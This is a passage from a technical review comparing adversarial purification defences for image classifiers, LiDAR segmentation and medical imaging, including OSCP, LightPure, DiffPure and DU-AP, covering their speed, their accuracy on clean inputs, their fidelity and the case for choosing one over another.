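OSCP starts from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator whose denoising network has about 860 million parameters. To save computation, this network works on a compressed code $c$ instead of the pixels. Lei and colleagues convert it into a *consistency model*, which turns a code at any noise level into a clean one in a single step. During training, the original diffusion model denoises a code by one step, and the new network learns to produce the same output from the code before and after that step. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce another's results.

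They also add an attack to the training noise. With $w$ for Gaussian noise, $\delta_c$ for a perturbation of the code and $\alpha(t)$ for the share of the code's variance left at time $t$, the training input is

$$v=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,c+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,(w+\delta_c).$$

A second loss term compares the output with the clean code directly, so the network learns to remove the noise and the perturbation together.

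OSCP's training input doesn't quite match its input in use, when the attacker has already altered the image before the purifier adds noise. The perturbation has weight $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$ in use and $\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}$ in training, and the two are equal only when $\alpha(t)=\tfrac12$. At the noise level in Lei and colleagues' main tests, Stable Diffusion's usual schedule gives weights of about 0.87 in use and 0.50 in training, so the network has to remove a relatively stronger perturbation than it was trained on.

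A single large jump can lose the shape of an object, so OSCP runs a conventional edge detector on the received image and gives the edges to the network as a guide. This guide partly acts as a data term, because it keeps the result close to the outlines in $y$ but not to every pixel value. An attacker could try to alter the edges too, but that would probably require a more visible change.

The whole process takes about 0.1 seconds for a 512 × 512 image and 0.5 seconds for a 1,024 × 1,024 image. The paper lists the hardware as an NVIDIA F40, which is probably a misprint. On the same hardware, DiffPure took about 11 seconds and the guided diffusion purifier of Wang and colleagues took about 9, so the claimed hundredfold speed-up is fair.

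LightPure uses a GAN instead of distillation. In training, it adds noise to a clean image to make $x_1$, then adds more noise to make $x_2$. A generator turns $x_2$ into a clean image in one pass. Training then adds noise to this image, and a second network learns to distinguish the result from the real $x_1$. When Khalili and colleagues tried a single noise step, the generator mostly learned to copy its input, which preserves attacks as well as clean images, and robustness fell by more than half.

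LightPure purifies an image by adding noise once and running the generator once. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, purification and classification together took about 200 milliseconds. That is fast for a generative purifier but twice the time between LiDAR scans. The images were also only 32 × 32 pixels, and a range image has 64 times as many pixels.

Newer methods continue the trend, mostly on more powerful hardware:

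- *DBLP* (2025) also uses distillation and reports 0.2 seconds per image.
- FMVP learns a direct path from attacked videos to clean ones. It takes 1.44 seconds per video with ten steps, 2.5 times as fast as DiffPure with DDIM.
- Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blur the image slightly and restore it with a diffusion model made for sharpening. They report an average speed-up of 44 times over other diffusion defences.

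These ratios depend heavily on the baseline. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a filter-based defence, reports that DiffPure takes 17.07 seconds on ImageNet, while Lei and colleagues measured 11 seconds at the same noise level. DRIFT's own defence takes 0.4 milliseconds and uses 0.03 GB of memory, while DiffPure uses about 7 GB. Distillation has made generative purifiers about a hundred times faster, but a few filters are still hundreds of times faster than the distilled purifiers.

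### What happens to clean inputs

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier labelled 80.55% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 73.53% when the images were first purified with Wang and colleagues' method, 75.77% with DiffPure and 77.63% with OSCP. The edge guide seems to account for some of OSCP's advantage, since adding it to the basic one-step purifier raised clean accuracy from 75.0% to 77.0%. However, that test used only 500 images, so the gain was ten images.

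Purifiers seem to lose more clean accuracy when classes are harder to tell apart. In Wesego and Rooshenas' BPDA tests, ScoreOpt-O, ScoreOpt-N, AAOpt and TARO-2 lost 1 to 5 points on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 7 to 12 points on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, though the purifiers' settings also differed between the two datasets. LightPure lost about 4 points on CIFAR-10 but almost nothing on GTSRB, where the traffic signs have bold shapes designed to be easy to tell apart.

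Large images don't necessarily make the loss in accuracy worse. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested DiffCAP, a diffusion purifier, on full-resolution web pages of the kind AI agents read. Accuracy on 200 clean pages fell by 2.5 points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much purification changes the image. Lei and colleagues compared 1,000 clean images with attacked and purified versions. The attacked images had a PSNR of 34.21 dB, while those purified by OSCP and DiffPure had 24.13 and 24.11 dB. The purified images therefore had about ten times the squared error of the attacked ones. Both purifiers ran at a higher noise level than in their main tests, which probably exaggerates the difference. The classifier still did much better on the purified images, because the new errors don't point in the direction the attacker chose.

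*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found the same pattern by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes in an image. The purifiers rarely restored the original image and more often smoothed the perturbation into something less harmful. Simple filters and JPEG compression left clean images almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers noticeably altered their structure.

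There are no comparable figures for DU-AP on clean scans, although its data term gives some reason for optimism.

### Blurring detail or inventing it

As the pole-and-wall example showed, a denoiser trained on squared error averages the possible clean images, while DiffPure samples one of them. The denoiser therefore blurs detail, and DiffPure can add detail that was not in the original image.

Squared error favours the average. Suppose a clean image $x$ has become a noisy image $v$. With an exact model, DiffPure's output $x'$ is an independent draw from the same distribution of possible clean images as $x$. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of either one, so

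$$\mathbb E\big[\|x-x'\|_2^2\mid v\big]=2\,\mathbb E\big[\|x-\mathbb E[x\mid v]\|_2^2\mid v\big].$$

If the pole and the wall 0.3 m behind it are equally likely, the average is always off by 0.15 m. A sample is exactly right half the time and off by 0.3 m otherwise, so its mean squared error is twice as large. But the sample is always on a real surface, so a segmentation network might still segment it more accurately.

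A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a local mistake in purification can cause a local error even when the rest of the scene is perfect, whereas a few wrong pixels rarely change a classifier's single label for the whole image. Thin objects are most at risk, since DU-AP's horizontal smoothing shifts the values at their edges. Still, on SemanticPOSS at $\epsilon=6$, DU-AP restored 58% of the IoU that the attack had removed from poles, almost the same as its average over all classes, while ATOP restored 44%. For fences, DU-AP restored 45% and ATOP 56%.

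Choosing a purifier is harder for medical images, because a fidelity score averaged over the image can't show that a purifier is safe for diagnosis. Suppose a 512 × 512 scan contains a 5 × 5 pixel lesion that is brighter than its surroundings by a fifth of the full scale. A purifier that erased the lesion and changed nothing else would score a PSNR of 54 dB, far better than any purifier in the ImageNet comparison.

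Invented detail is probably the more dangerous error when a doctor reads the purified image, because the doctor can see blur but can't tell that a realistic patch of healthy tissue was invented. If only a network reads the image, a blurred lesion may be just as harmful. In either case, testers should measure how often the purifier removes or creates a finding. Wesego and Rooshenas designed TARO for classification and leave detection and segmentation to future work, so its good clean accuracy may not carry over to those tasks.

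### Training data and new conditions

DiffPure and TARO can use an existing diffusion model trained on clean images. LightPure also needs only unlabelled clean images, but its designers have to train it separately for each dataset and search for suitable noise levels. OSCP also needs attacked images, and therefore labels and a classifier to attack. Lei and colleagues used 40,000 ImageNet images and attacks on a ResNet-50.

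OSCP's dependence on one classifier did less harm than it might have. Three classifiers with other designs kept between 71.6% and 77.8% accuracy behind OSCP under attacks that ignored the purifier. The weights, which Lei and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, also worked on faces. With the ArcFace recognition network, training on attacks raised robust accuracy from 83.4% to 86.8%, so most of the protection came from the pretrained model and the edge guide.

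*FlowPure* (2025) compares the two kinds of training more directly. It uses a continuous normalising flow, a network that gradually transforms one distribution of images into another. One version is trained on known attacks and the other on Gaussian noise. The attack-trained version did best when the attacker didn't know about the purifier, without reducing clean accuracy. Against fully informed attackers, the Gaussian version outperformed earlier purifiers. Training on attacked images can therefore improve fidelity and robustness to uninformed attackers without preparing a purifier for fully informed ones.

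The basic method of Dai and colleagues relies on a sharpening model trained on clean images, and the operator can choose to include a stage that adds examples of attacks.

A broad prior can also help with damage that no attacker caused. Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO-2 on five common corruptions of CIFAR-10 and raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 89.1%. Most of the gain came from Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 92.0%, which is unsurprising for a method built on Gaussian denoisers. On images with altered brightness, TARO-2 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 91.3%. Adding the model of adversarial perturbations lowered the average to 87.4%, as expected for damage that isn't adversarial.

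Gkillas and colleagues claim that DU-AP's basis in optimisation helps it generalise to new data, but their vehicle test supports this only weakly. The horizontal term may transfer well, since walls are smooth for any LiDAR, but the denoiser was trained on particular scans. A sensor with different beam spacing changes the input to a 3 × 3 filter.

### Are unrolled layers explainable?

Gkillas and colleagues claim that DU-AP is explainable. This is true of its layout, since an engineer can point to where the received image re-enters, where the smoothing happens and where the denoiser runs, but it is much less true of what the trained network does.

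Nearly all the parameters belong to the denoiser, an ordinary convolutional network. If each of the five stages has its own step size $\eta$, penalty weight $b$ and row convolution with three weights, these add up to 25 parameters, each with a meaning in the derivation. A denoiser of the published design has about 112,000. The derivation explains why the purifier includes a denoiser, but not why this denoiser removes one particular bump and keeps another.

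Even the 25 numbers may not keep their meaning. In the correct data step, the denoiser's output $z$ appears only in the product $bz$, so multiplying the denoiser's final weights and biases by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 changes nothing in that term. The step also contains $bx$, but the central weight of the trainable row convolution can compensate for the change there. If the first stage, which has no denoiser output yet, keeps its own $b$, the purifier then returns exactly the same $x$ for every input with a penalty weight ten times smaller. So $b=0.1$ doesn't mean that the purifier relies on the denoiser less than it would with $b=1$.

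A designer could restore some of the meaning by fixing the denoiser's scale and using the exact horizontal difference operator instead of a trainable one. A gradient-step denoiser would restore more of it, because it has an explicit regulariser. Engineers could then check whether the objective falls from stage to stage, which they can't do in DU-AP because it never computes $R$. These restrictions might reduce accuracy, but nobody has measured the effect.

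Interpretability is not a strong reason to prefer DU-AP over a generative purifier. Each unrolled stage of DU-AP produces a range image in ordinary units, so an engineer can see at which stage a pole disappeared. But a diffusion purifier also produces a denoised image at every step, and any purifier lets the engineer compare $y$ with $x$. PurSAMERE and ScoreOpt even have an explicit objective to monitor, although they rely on much larger networks.

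### Choosing a purifier

A small model-based purifier is best suited to a system where a fixed sensor feeds a fixed network, with a short deadline and limited power. A LiDAR system on a production car fits this description. Its range images have a regular structure, the manufacturer can collect plenty of scans, and the same purifier will run on millions of them. A small purifier also takes little compute to attack properly, so engineers can test every new version against an informed attacker.

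Even then, unrolling is worthwhile only when the data step does something that is difficult for an ordinary denoiser of the same size to learn, such as enforcing a hard limit on how far any point may move.

A generative purifier makes more sense for varied photographs, especially when the operator can't retrain the classifier or predict the attack. A service that checks uploaded images can usually tolerate a one-second delay, and it can reuse a diffusion model trained on far more images than the operator could collect. One purifier can also protect several classifiers. When a second is too long, OSCP offers most of these advantages in a tenth of a second, if a server GPU is available and the operator accepts some training on attacks.

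For segmentation and medical imaging, the detail that the newest generative purifiers change matters more than their speed. An operator could reasonably choose a slower or less robust purifier that does not alter clean images, or use no purifier if attacks are unlikely and missing a lesion or pedestrian because of purification would be worse than a successful attack.
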